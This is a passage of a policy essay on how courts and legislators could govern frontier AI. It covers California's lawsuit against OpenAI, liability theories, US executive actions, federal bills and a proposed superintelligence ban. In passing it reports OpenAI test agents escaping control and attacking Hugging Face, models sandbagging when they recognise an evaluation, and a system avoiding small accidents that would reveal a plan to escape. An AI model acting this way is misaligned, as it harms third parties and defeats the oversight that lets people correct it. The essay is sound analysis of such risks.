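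California makes two claims. The first is under section 17200 of its Business and Professions Code, the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its tests but failed to follow its own policies. He wants an injunction, the surrender of profits from the risky practices, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

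The size of the penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. The two named defendants would owe $400,000 between them if it counts each of 80 losses of control, or $88 million if it counts each of the 17,600 hostile actions. The court could also count misleading statements, as a California appeals court did in 2022 when it upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

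For public nuisance, Bonta relies on section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets authorized officials end a nuisance. A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with the health, comfort or property of a considerable number of people. Because Hugging Face is only one company, Bonta argues that anyone who depends on an internet-connected computer is exposed to the next escape.

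Courts disagree about how far this doctrine extends. In 2017 a California appeals court required three companies to pay for removing lead paint from homes because they had promoted it for interiors while knowing that it was poisonous. Four years later the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law did not cover the marketing and sale of a lawful product. OpenAI will probably prefer the Oklahoma reasoning, but it fits this case poorly because OpenAI was running the test agents itself, not selling them. The case is more like one against a quarry whose blasting throws rocks onto the neighbors' land.

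*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri, who said the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He added that since July OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. These later improvements may persuade a judge that a broad order is unnecessary, but they do not rebut the claim that OpenAI's earlier promises were false.

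Neither claim depends on how much computation was used to train the models, as duties under SB 53 do, or on whether OpenAI had released them. European Union law is less clear about such models. According to a related-news link in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the EU's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about hacking by their agents, and legal experts dispute whether the AI Act applies.

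### Why abatement can act earlier than damages

A court can award damages only after a loss, but it can order abatement while a danger still exists, without waiting for agents to disable a hospital. The state has to show that OpenAI's way of testing agents continues to threaten the public, and the July attack is evidence of that threat. The court could, for example, require independent monitoring of every large test, or forbid tests of dangerous models on networks with any route to the internet. In an urgent case, it could issue a preliminary injunction while the lawsuit continues.

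This makes abatement the closest thing in general law to a binding safety standard, but it has drawbacks. An abatement order would cover only OpenAI. A judge without technical staff would have to write it precisely enough to follow and enforce, and update it as the models improved. The order would also require some proof of danger, which California has because the agents attacked a real company. If the first serious escape were catastrophic enough, the proof would come too late for any court to act on it.

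Even the threat of an order may have some influence. On September 25, OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models, which ended on October 1. Florida filed its request for outside oversight that same September. Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that in September 2025 Bonta called Adam Raine's death avoidable but was encouraged by talks with Altman; fourteen months later, he was asking a court to impose changes.

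### A lawsuit to halt frontier development

Four days before California sued, four nonprofits asked the same court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new frontier models, which is much more than California requested. The nonprofits are Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI, and they use the same two legal theories as Bonta. Bot Mutiny lists the five practices they call unlawful: recursive self-improvement; developing artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as humans in all areas) or superintelligence; and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers, or can escape their developers' control.

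The hacking claim has the firmest basis because breaking into computers is already a crime. No statute in force in California forbids building superintelligence, so the plaintiffs have to persuade the court that building it is in itself a nuisance or an unfair business practice.

Unlike an attorney general, the nonprofits must also show that they are entitled to sue. Private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). This could be enough, since the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a medical association in 2023. For nuisance, a private plaintiff needs a special injury, different from the one the general public suffers, which is harder to show when the danger is to all of humanity.

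Much of the evidence is warnings from the companies' own leaders. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, and Musk has spoken of "civilization destruction". Such statements help prove that the companies knew of a danger, which mattered in the lead paint case, but they are weaker evidence that the next model will cause the harm. A judge would also hesitate to halt an industry over a question that Congress and the state legislature are debating.

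If the court did issue such an order, it would solve an antitrust problem for the companies. Bot Mutiny mentions a separate suit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI unit of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Competitors who privately agree to slow down risk breaking antitrust law, but they could hardly be at fault for obeying an injunction that bound them all.

### Making developers pay for near misses

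Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, believes that damages could also reduce the risk of catastrophe if courts changed how they calculate them. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposes strict liability for harm from dangerous AI systems because he considers building or deploying them an "abnormally dangerous activity". Courts already put blasting in this category, so a company that uses explosives pays for the damage even if it took every reasonable precaution. A negligence rule requires the victim to identify a precaution the developer should have taken, which is difficult when even experts do not know how to make a system safe.

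Strict liability alone is not enough, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Weil therefore wants punitive damages after near misses, meaning accidents that are small enough to compensate but could easily have been far worse. Suppose a company worth $100 billion plans to test AI agents. The test has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe and a 1 in 50 chance of causing a small accident costing $20 million.

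Expected harm from catastrophe: $10 trillion ÷ 10,000 = $1 billion

Expected payment for catastrophe: $100 billion ÷ 10,000 = $10 million

Expected payment for small accidents: $20 million ÷ 50 = $400,000

With ordinary damages, the company expects to pay $10.4 million for a test that does about $1 billion of expected harm. A safeguard that cost $300 million and halved both risks would prevent some $500 million of that harm. But it would save the company only $5.2 million, so the company would not buy it. Weil's punitive damages charge the missing $990 million to the small accidents. Only one test in 50 leads to such an accident, so each accident has to carry 50 times the amount:

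$990 million × 50 = $49.5 billion

The company now expects to pay about $1 billion for the test. The safeguard saves it about $500 million and is worth buying. Weil would concentrate these damages on accidents that share a cause with the catastrophe, so that preventing them also makes the catastrophe less likely.

Critics of liability object that a company can pay only so much, and that after the worst kind of catastrophe there might be no court left to hear the case. Weil's plan meets both objections by collecting the money earlier, after a near miss, while the company is still solvent and the courts are still open. But it works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. If the chance of a small accident were 1 in 500, the award would have to be $495 billion, almost five times what the company is worth. Without a near miss, no one could collect anything, and a system planning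 to escape human control would have good reason to avoid small accidents that might give it away. Weil accepts that liability would not be enough in that case.

The award also depends on the probability of catastrophe, which nobody knows. If the jury put it at 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the punitive damages would fall from $49.5 billion to about $5 billion. Expert witnesses could defend either probability. Very large awards would also give companies a reason to conceal near misses, which regulators most need to hear about.

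American law is currently an obstacle too. California allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud, a requirement that Weil would drop. The US Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and in this example they are 2,475 times the compensation. In 1993, however, the Court upheld an award 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm than it did. A legislature could remove California's requirement but not the Supreme Court's limit, which is based on the Constitution.

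The Hugging Face attack is close to the kind of accident Weil has in mind. Hugging Face would have to sue for its own losses and would face another obstacle, because the rule on abnormally dangerous activities generally covers physical harm, not the cost of cleaning up a computer network. Bonta's claim for $2,500 per violation requires no such injury, but the amount doesn't reflect how much worse the attack could have been.

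### The EU's product liability directive

The European Union has settled by legislation some questions that American judges are still deciding. Its revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so families do not have to persuade a judge, as Garcia did, that an app is one. Manufacturers are strictly liable for defects. Families can claim for death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm, and the directive sets no upper limit on compensation.

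It also helps them prove their case. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which in a case like the Raines' might include test results and records from its monitoring system. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the injury, so a violation of the AI Act could help a victim win compensation. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused the injury, the claimant only has to show that this is likely. The court then presumes it, though the company may rebut the presumption.

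Bad advice may still fall outside the rules, because the directive does not treat information as a product. An Austrian newspaper column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader injured her foot. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A chatbot is both software and a source of information, so European judges will have to make a distinction much like the one between the mushroom book and the Character.AI app.

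The directive offers almost no protection against a future escape. Only individuals can claim under it, which excludes a company such as Hugging Face, and they cannot claim for property used exclusively for professional purposes. It provides only compensation, not punitive damages for harm that might have happened. A manufacturer is also not liable if it proves that it never put the product on the market, as OpenAI could with experimental agents. Victims of an unreleased system would have to prove fault under national law. The Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make that easier but withdrew it in 2025.

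## United States federal control over the release of models

Congress has passed a law on one present harm of generative AI, sexual deepfakes, but none on the release of frontier models. The executive branch has instead built up control over those models through executive orders, an export restriction and agreements with companies. Several members of Congress now want to write that control into law, and their bills differ most over who decides that a model is too dangerous to release.

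### A narrow statute on sexual deepfakes

President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on May 19, 2025, after the House passed it by 409 votes to 2. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, whether the images are real or made with AI. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Online platforms must also remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows, and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty.

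Platforms had until May 19, 2026, to set up a removal process, so X was not yet required to have one when large numbers of Grok's images appeared there that January. The requirement would have helped only partly, because a victim has to find a picture before reporting it. The Act covers publishing an image, whereas the EU's new ban applies to the company whose system generates it. Neither law covers a fake picture of a woman in a bikini.

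The Act's narrowness has advantages. It needs no compute threshold, new agency or forecast. A platform can usually tell from the image whether the law applies, which is easier than judging an unreleased frontier model.

### The order against state AI laws

The Trump administration's first big step on AI law was to try to get rid of state rules. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order called "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". A few days earlier, he demanded "only One Rulebook" in a social media post, which National Law Review's *Trump’s December Surprise Takes Aim at State AI Laws* (2025) reproduces. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also directed the Commerce Department to list the laws it found most burdensome, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from the states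 that had them.

The order did not cancel any state law. A president cannot do that alone, because preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject, requires a statute or an agency rule made under one. The task force has to persuade judges that a state law violates the Constitution, for instance by burdening trade between states too heavily. That argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork even though it affected farmers in other states. Bullock (2025), a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, found the order virtually identical in substance to a draft that leaked in November, so the legal problems identified in the draft remained. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later in the same month as the order.

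### From early access to an export ban

The administration's view of frontier models changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers could give the government up to 30 days of access to a new model before release. The government would test the model against a classified benchmark and help choose the "trusted partners" that would get early access. Section 3(c) of the order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

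Just Security notes that the order invokes no statute, and that a mandatory system would need one. Without a statute, the government may accept a model that a company offers but cannot demand it. The essay *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* argues that the framework is unlikely to stay voluntary, because early access is commercially valuable and the benchmark is classified, so a company must take part to learn whether its model is covered.

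Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter requiring export licenses for Mythos and its sister model Fable, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). Researchers had found ways around the models' safeguards. Export regulations allow the department to impose a license requirement on one company by letter, without writing a general rule. They also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners' use of Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 open to the public. A public service cannot easily check every customer's citizenship, and Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone on June 12 before they returned on July 1.

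According to Mills, this was the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to model weights. (A January 2025 rule would have covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration dropped it before companies had to comply.) The legal basis is firmer than that of the June order, since the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the department wide powers. Anthropic could still have argued that a foreigner who types a question into Fable receives an answer and not the weights, which stay on the company's servers. But the 2018 act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review of agency action, so a company can bring mainly constitutional claims.

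Two weeks later, on June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said it did so at the government's request, and in this case the government used no legal instrument. Altman called the change "bad news". RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not want such a government process to become "the long-term default". On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch.

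On September 29, AI companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "Super Intelligence" being the administration's name for all AI. The commitments are voluntary. A White House body called the Super Intelligence Force oversees the policy. According to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), its leader is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Reuters reported that minimum standards for internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, so the companies must choose auditors before they know the standards.

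No statute makes the Accord binding, but a company that publicly promises an audit and then avoids it could face a deception claim, as OpenAI already does over its statements about ChatGPT. Such claims would give the Accord some indirect legal force, provided the promises are specific enough for a court to tell when a company has broken them.

### Licensing without a licensing law

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that these steps have created a licensing system in practice. He concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but says the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it first and when the public may have it. In his view, OpenAI's agreement to a limited release was not really free, because the company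 had seen what happened to Anthropic. His October article for Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), adds that the unpublished framework leaves outsiders unsure which models it covers and whether developers may share them with foreign governments.

The argument is persuasive about that summer, when a company delayed a finished product because the government asked and released it when the government agreed. It is less certain that the government could block a release indefinitely if the developer refused to delay it. Just Security expects courts to stop any permit system that lacks a plausible statutory basis, although the exemption in the export law would make it harder for them to intervene if the government used another letter.

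Calling the federal framework "licensing" overstates the protections it gives developers. An applicant for an ordinary license can usually read the criteria, expect an answer by a certain date, and appeal. The federal framework has no published criteria, and because it disclaims being a licensing system, there is formally no decision to appeal.

The framework also covers only a small part of the danger. According to an Axios report that Techdirt quotes, the government tests a model's cyber abilities. That leaves out a model's ability to improve itself or evade oversight. Because the 30-day period ends at public release, a developer could also use a new model internally for months before the government saw it.

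### Five texts, from strict to lenient

Five proposals would replace or supplement this arrangement with a statute. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the 269-page Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026. On July 23 they introduced its frontier-model provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls the seven weeks from draft to bill fast for Congress. Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor.

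Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft on October 16. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act followed around the start of December, as did a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) note in *The strongest AI bills yet* that SAFE is the only one of the three December texts with support from both parties.

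All of them give the main role to the Commerce Department, where a small body called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests models. A dash in the table means the sponsors' summaries and the press comparisons give no detail on that point.

| | SAFE AI Act draft | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act | Great American AI Act draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
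| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Licensed verification organizations, twice a year | Evaluators who certify themselves |
| Who can block a model, and when | The Commerce Secretary, if it seems unacceptably dangerous | The Commerce Department, by refusing approval | The Commerce Department, if it is dangerous | – | A federal court, if a catastrophe is foreseeable and imminent |
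| Liability and penalties | Liability for unintended actions against third parties; civil penalties | – | – | Up to $1 million per violation per day | – |
| Internal deployment | Tests before internal use | Approval applies to release | – | Developer must manage risks from internal use | Rules on escapes and automated AI research |
| Preemption | None; states may go further | None for stronger state laws | None for stronger state laws | State laws on model development, for three years | State frontier laws, and state orders to suspend a model over catastrophic risk |
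| Sources of delay | 18 months for most measures | Setting up verifiers | Setting up verifiers | Licensing verifiers | No licensing of evaluators to wait for |

The Great American AI Act draft is close to California's SB 53. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft uses the same revenue test for large developers and the same casualty and damage figures for catastrophic risk. The draft adds audits and much heavier penalties. Fines can reach $1 million per day for each violation, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. A developer that ignored one duty for 90 days could owe $90 million, compared with at most $1 million for a single violation in California.

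The draft also covers some incidents that California's law misses. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that a "critical safety incident" need not have hurt anyone, so an agent that escaped and copied its weights could count. However, the draft applies only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue. A rich laboratory that worked on superintelligence and sold nothing would have no duties under the draft, though it has light ones under California's law.

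The FRONTIER Act of July addressed that problem by tying coverage to spending on AI research, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. The bill's text, published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan as *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), also defines catastrophic risk to include harm from developing, storing or using a model, so a model can pose such a risk before it is released. But the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the bill still let developers decide whether to release a model that posed a serious threat. The revised version gives the government power to block such a model, though it sets no binding safety standards.

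### How each text would stop a dangerous model

Suppose that a few days before a developer plans to release a model, an evaluator discovers that it gives expert help with a biological weapon. The MONITOR Act would bar the developer from releasing it without approval, and SAFE would let the Commerce Secretary forbid the release.

Blocking a model would take longer under Anthropic's draft bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that an evaluator would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk. The department would then have to petition a federal court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the department would have to make its own detailed case, and that the judge would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. The judge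 would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode complains that the draft doesn't require the judge to consider the harm of releasing it.

A court can issue a temporary order within hours, so the government might still act in time, but only if its lawyers had a well-prepared case about a model they had perhaps never tested. After criticism of the draft, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

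A rule requiring approval only for release would not have applied to the incident at Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not released the models involved. SAFE requires tests before internal deployment, but OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, so the outcome would have depended on whether government evaluators insisted on a safer environment. SAFE's liability rule might help more, because a statute that made developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties could give Hugging Face a direct claim, which it probably lacks under the rule on abnormally dangerous activities.

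Testing also costs money and needs skilled people. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that a similar proposal would be binding only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep pace with every release. The study suggests that with only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. This favors SAFE's design, as long as Congress funds the testing. Without that funding, either the tests would become superficial or finished models would wait in a queue.

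### SAFE's limits on the growth of capabilities

SAFE is the only one of the five with provisions to control how fast AI improves. Hashim and colleagues quote a provision that would let CAISI require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or bounds on what goes into developing frontier models. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Together, these powers would let CAISI forbid fully automated AI research, the most direct route to recursive self-improvement.

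Suppose, for example, that CAISI measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can finish, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. A developer's best model can do 10-hour tasks, and without a bound that length would double every three months. Under the bound, CAISI allows it to double only every six months.

Without the limit, after one year: 10 × 2^4 = 160 hours

With the limit, after one year: 10 × 2^2 = 40 hours

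The limit would leave the company's best model at a quarter of the task length it would otherwise have reached. That would give evaluators time to study each stage and legislators time to react.

Compliance with the limit would be hard to measure. A company would have reason to test its models badly, and a model that recognized an evaluation might underperform. Abilities can also jump when someone finds a better way to use an existing model, so a developer could break the limit without any further training. A cap on inputs, such as the computing power spent on research, would be easier to check, but better methods would still produce more progress from the same chips. The human oversight requirement may be the most useful of the three, because inspectors already working inside the company could see whether people still designed and reviewed the experiments.

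Most of SAFE would take effect 18 months after enactment. If Congress passed it on March 1, 2027, the evaluations, standards and growth limits would begin around September 1, 2028. The AI Futures Project forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will exist by then. If Erdil's date of 2040 is more accurate, 18 months is a reasonable time to hire evaluators and write rules.

The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders would take effect almost immediately. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes it as a power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". To use it well, the Secretary would need information, which would have to come from the companies, whistleblowers or the existing voluntary tests until the evaluators arrived. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable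 Triggers* raises the related problem that such proposals assume somebody can recognize an imminent catastrophe. Congress could reduce the problem by listing a few observable triggers, such as a model copying its weights outside the company, and by starting the evaluations sooner.

### Unchecked discretion

A government that can block a model's release can also use that power to punish the developer. Since February 2026 the administration has been in a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the military use of Claude, and it has tried to designate the company a "supply chain risk". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the June export action was part of this dispute, and calls the result an "arbitrary, post-hoc system". The link is unproven, and the reported weakness in the models' safeguards could also explain the action without any intent to punish.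 Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But outsiders cannot easily tell which explanation is right when the government publishes neither its rules nor its reasons.

A government could also ask for favors. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that officials who can block a company's revenue can extract concessions, perhaps reasonable ones at first and later ones about what a model may say. Conner imagines an administration that gives the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, early access to a powerful model before an election.

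Replies to this objection differ over when a judge should step in. Anthropic's draft would require a court order before the government could block anything, and would stop other agencies from suspending a model by another route. Anthropic had just lost two products because of a letter, so it had an obvious reason to want this. Conner would let the executive act first, but only temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a vote in Congress to overturn its decision. This seems the better balance for fast-moving dangers, because releasing a dangerous model by mistake may be impossible to undo, whereas a mistaken delay of a few weeks costs a company money, as it did Anthropic in June. A short time limit matters as much as access to the courts, because the industry moves so quickly that a slow appeal could ruin a developer even if the developer won.

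SAFE's public criteria would also help. A company could compare its model with government standards before applying, and could cite those standards if officials treated a rival more leniently. This is a strong argument for a statute even for people who think the present administration has used its power well, because any later administration would inherit the same informal powers.

### Regulatory capture

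Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. Anthropic's draft gave critics an unusually direct reason to worry about this, since the company had written rules that would apply to itself. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and a developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Hashim quotes Bullock's prediction that auditors in such a market would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. The draft would also have stopped the Commerce Department from ever setting standards for evaluators or for a safe model.

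*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a negotiating draft that would create a legal duty of care, let the government block models, and override state AI laws. Two days later, in September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders to demand that the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards and that independent audits be compulsory.

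Government testing removes the auditor's financial interest in pleasing the client, but regulatory capture is still possible. Evaluators who work in a company's offices every day may come to share its views, and the company may be their most likely next employer. Congress could rotate evaluators between developers and restrict their later employment, but both measures would make it harder to recruit from a very small group of experts.

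Capture can also take the form of rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Obernolte's office answers that the July FRONTIER Act spares smaller developers by covering only those that spend heavily on research. This spending cutoff works as long as dangerous models are expensive to make, but Congress would have to revisit it often as better training methods lower the cost.

### Open-weight models

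Once a developer publishes the weights of an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and change it. Axios reported that the government's voluntary framework leaves these models out. This is a serious gap, because a company can switch off a model on its own servers, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall published weights from thousands of computers. MIT researchers removed a Meta model's safeguards for about $200, showing that a developer's precautions may offer little protection after the weights are published.

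Supporters of open models fear that an approval requirement would put an end to them. A university or small company may earn nothing from a model and cannot monitor how people use it, so it could struggle to prove that a release is safe. The few firms that can sell access and monitor use would then control AI, concentrating power further. Thresholds based on spending address this concern for small developers, but not for a large company that wants to publish its best model.

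The Constitution might also limit an approval rule. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that export licensing of encryption source code was an unlawful restraint on speech, but it later withdrew that ruling so that it could rehear the case. A developer could argue that model weights deserve the same protection. The government could answer that programmers write source code partly to communicate with each other, whereas no one can learn an idea by reading a model's billions of weights.

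None of these bills reach foreign developers who publish weights abroad. RANE warns that limits on American releases may give Chinese rivals a victory. This is a real drawback for open models, because a user who cannot download an American model may download a Chinese one with fewer safeguards. It is a weaker argument against testing the strongest models before publication, because the first model published with a new dangerous ability makes that ability available to everyone.

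### What would remain for the states

Preemption has become less popular in Congress as the federal bills have become stricter. The Great American AI Act draft would displace state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged it the best federal framework proposed to that point, but harmful overall because of this clause. The FRONTIER Act of July covered a narrower subject, but Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out that its preemption would start immediately and never expire, while the private audit market meant to replace state oversight would take years to set up. The three December texts would not preempt stronger state laws. Maloy said SAFE would allow Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

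Supporters of a single national rule are reasonably concerned that the strictest state would in practice govern the whole country, because a developer cannot train a separate model for each state. A senator from Wyoming might fairly ask why Californians should decide how fast AI improves. This concern is a good reason for Congress to pass a strong law, but a poor reason to cancel state laws before the federal law works.

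Even the Great American AI Act draft appears to leave the states' laws on present harms intact. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* says the draft would not affect companion-chatbot laws such as California's SB 243, or laws of general applicability. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* says states could still regulate areas such as deceptive practices and product liability. The Raines' lawsuit could therefore continue, and Bonta's claims over the Hugging Face attack probably could too, because they rest on general law.

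But Trahan's office acknowledged that the draft would preempt California's law on training data and part of its law on marking synthetic content. Both laws address present harms, but the draft would preempt them because they regulate how developers build models. Many protections against present harms have to be built in at that stage. A state law requiring developers to train image generators to refuse requests to undress people might also count as regulating "development". The distinction between development and use does not match the distinction between catastrophic and everyday harm, so a preemption clause aimed at catastrophic harm can also remove protections against everyday harm.

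Anthropic's draft would protect child safety and civil rights laws by name, but its bar on state courts is more of a problem for Bonta. Calvin thinks the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order restricting frontier development. OpenAI could cite the draft against an abatement order, and Bonta could reply that he wants to change how the company tests its agents rather than suspend a model.

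Federal legislators who want to act on present harms are mostly writing separate bills. Schiff, who sponsors the MONITOR Act, has also introduced the SAFE KIDS Act (unrelated to the SAFE AI Act) with the Republican senator John Curtis. Office of Sen. John Curtis' *Curtis, Schiff Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children from AI Chatbot Risks* describes the bill as a response to children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support. Neither of Schiff's bills would help a voter who gets the wrong registration deadline from a chatbot.

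## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders (I-VT) and Representative Greg Casar (D-TX) introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) on September 23, 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and systems that might lead to it, whereas the licensing bills in Congress would let a developer release a powerful model once the government was satisfied with it. Sanders and Casar use "superintelligence" in its technical sense, unlike the Trump administration, so they do not mean to ban all AI. The main dispute about the bill is how much of today's AI its wording would ban anyway.

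### From a public statement to a bill

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The signatories included AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon.

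Sanders and Casar kept the prohibition but dropped the conditions for lifting it. Their ban is permanent, so it would stay in force until Congress repealed it, even if researchers agreed that superintelligence was safe and most voters wanted it. The bill also temporarily pauses less advanced systems, but the end of that pause depends on a government department being ready, regardless of what scientists or the public think.

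An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938, also defined superintelligence. According to Congress Docket, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill in 2025, and its definition refers to long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance. The bill would set up a federal testing program, so a loose definition might lead to some unnecessary tests for a developer, whereas in the Sanders and Casar bill it could lead to a prison sentence.

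### What the bill forbids

The Act would count a system as artificial superintelligence if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). A system would also count if it could work out how to destroy humanity, or take away its power, and then do it.

The bill also covers systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six such characteristics. Del Schlangen (2026) reports in the libertarian magazine Reason that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of them. Deployment includes internal use, so a superhuman AI researcher would be illegal even if its owner never released it, whereas the EU's AI Act might not cover such a system.

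The pause applies to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, the same figure as in the EU. It would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier calculation, at 3.6 × 10^25 operations, would have to wait. Its developer could stay below the line by training a model of the same size on less text:

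10^25 ÷ (6 × 4 × 10^11) ≈ 4.2 × 10^12 tokens

That is 4.2 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, which would normally make the model weaker. But as training methods improve, staying under the threshold would weaken models less.

The pause has no fixed end date, so a president could prolong it indefinitely by leaving the department's posts empty, or the department could end it quickly by issuing weak rules. After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a federal charter. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it.

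*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the plan, gives the department the job of monitoring frontier systems throughout their life cycle, with advice from a board of outside experts. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. The last task assumes that people could still destroy a superintelligence once it existed.

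Individuals who violate the Act could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution. Dissolution is a far stronger deterrent than California's penalty of $1 million per violation.

### Whose performance a system has to beat

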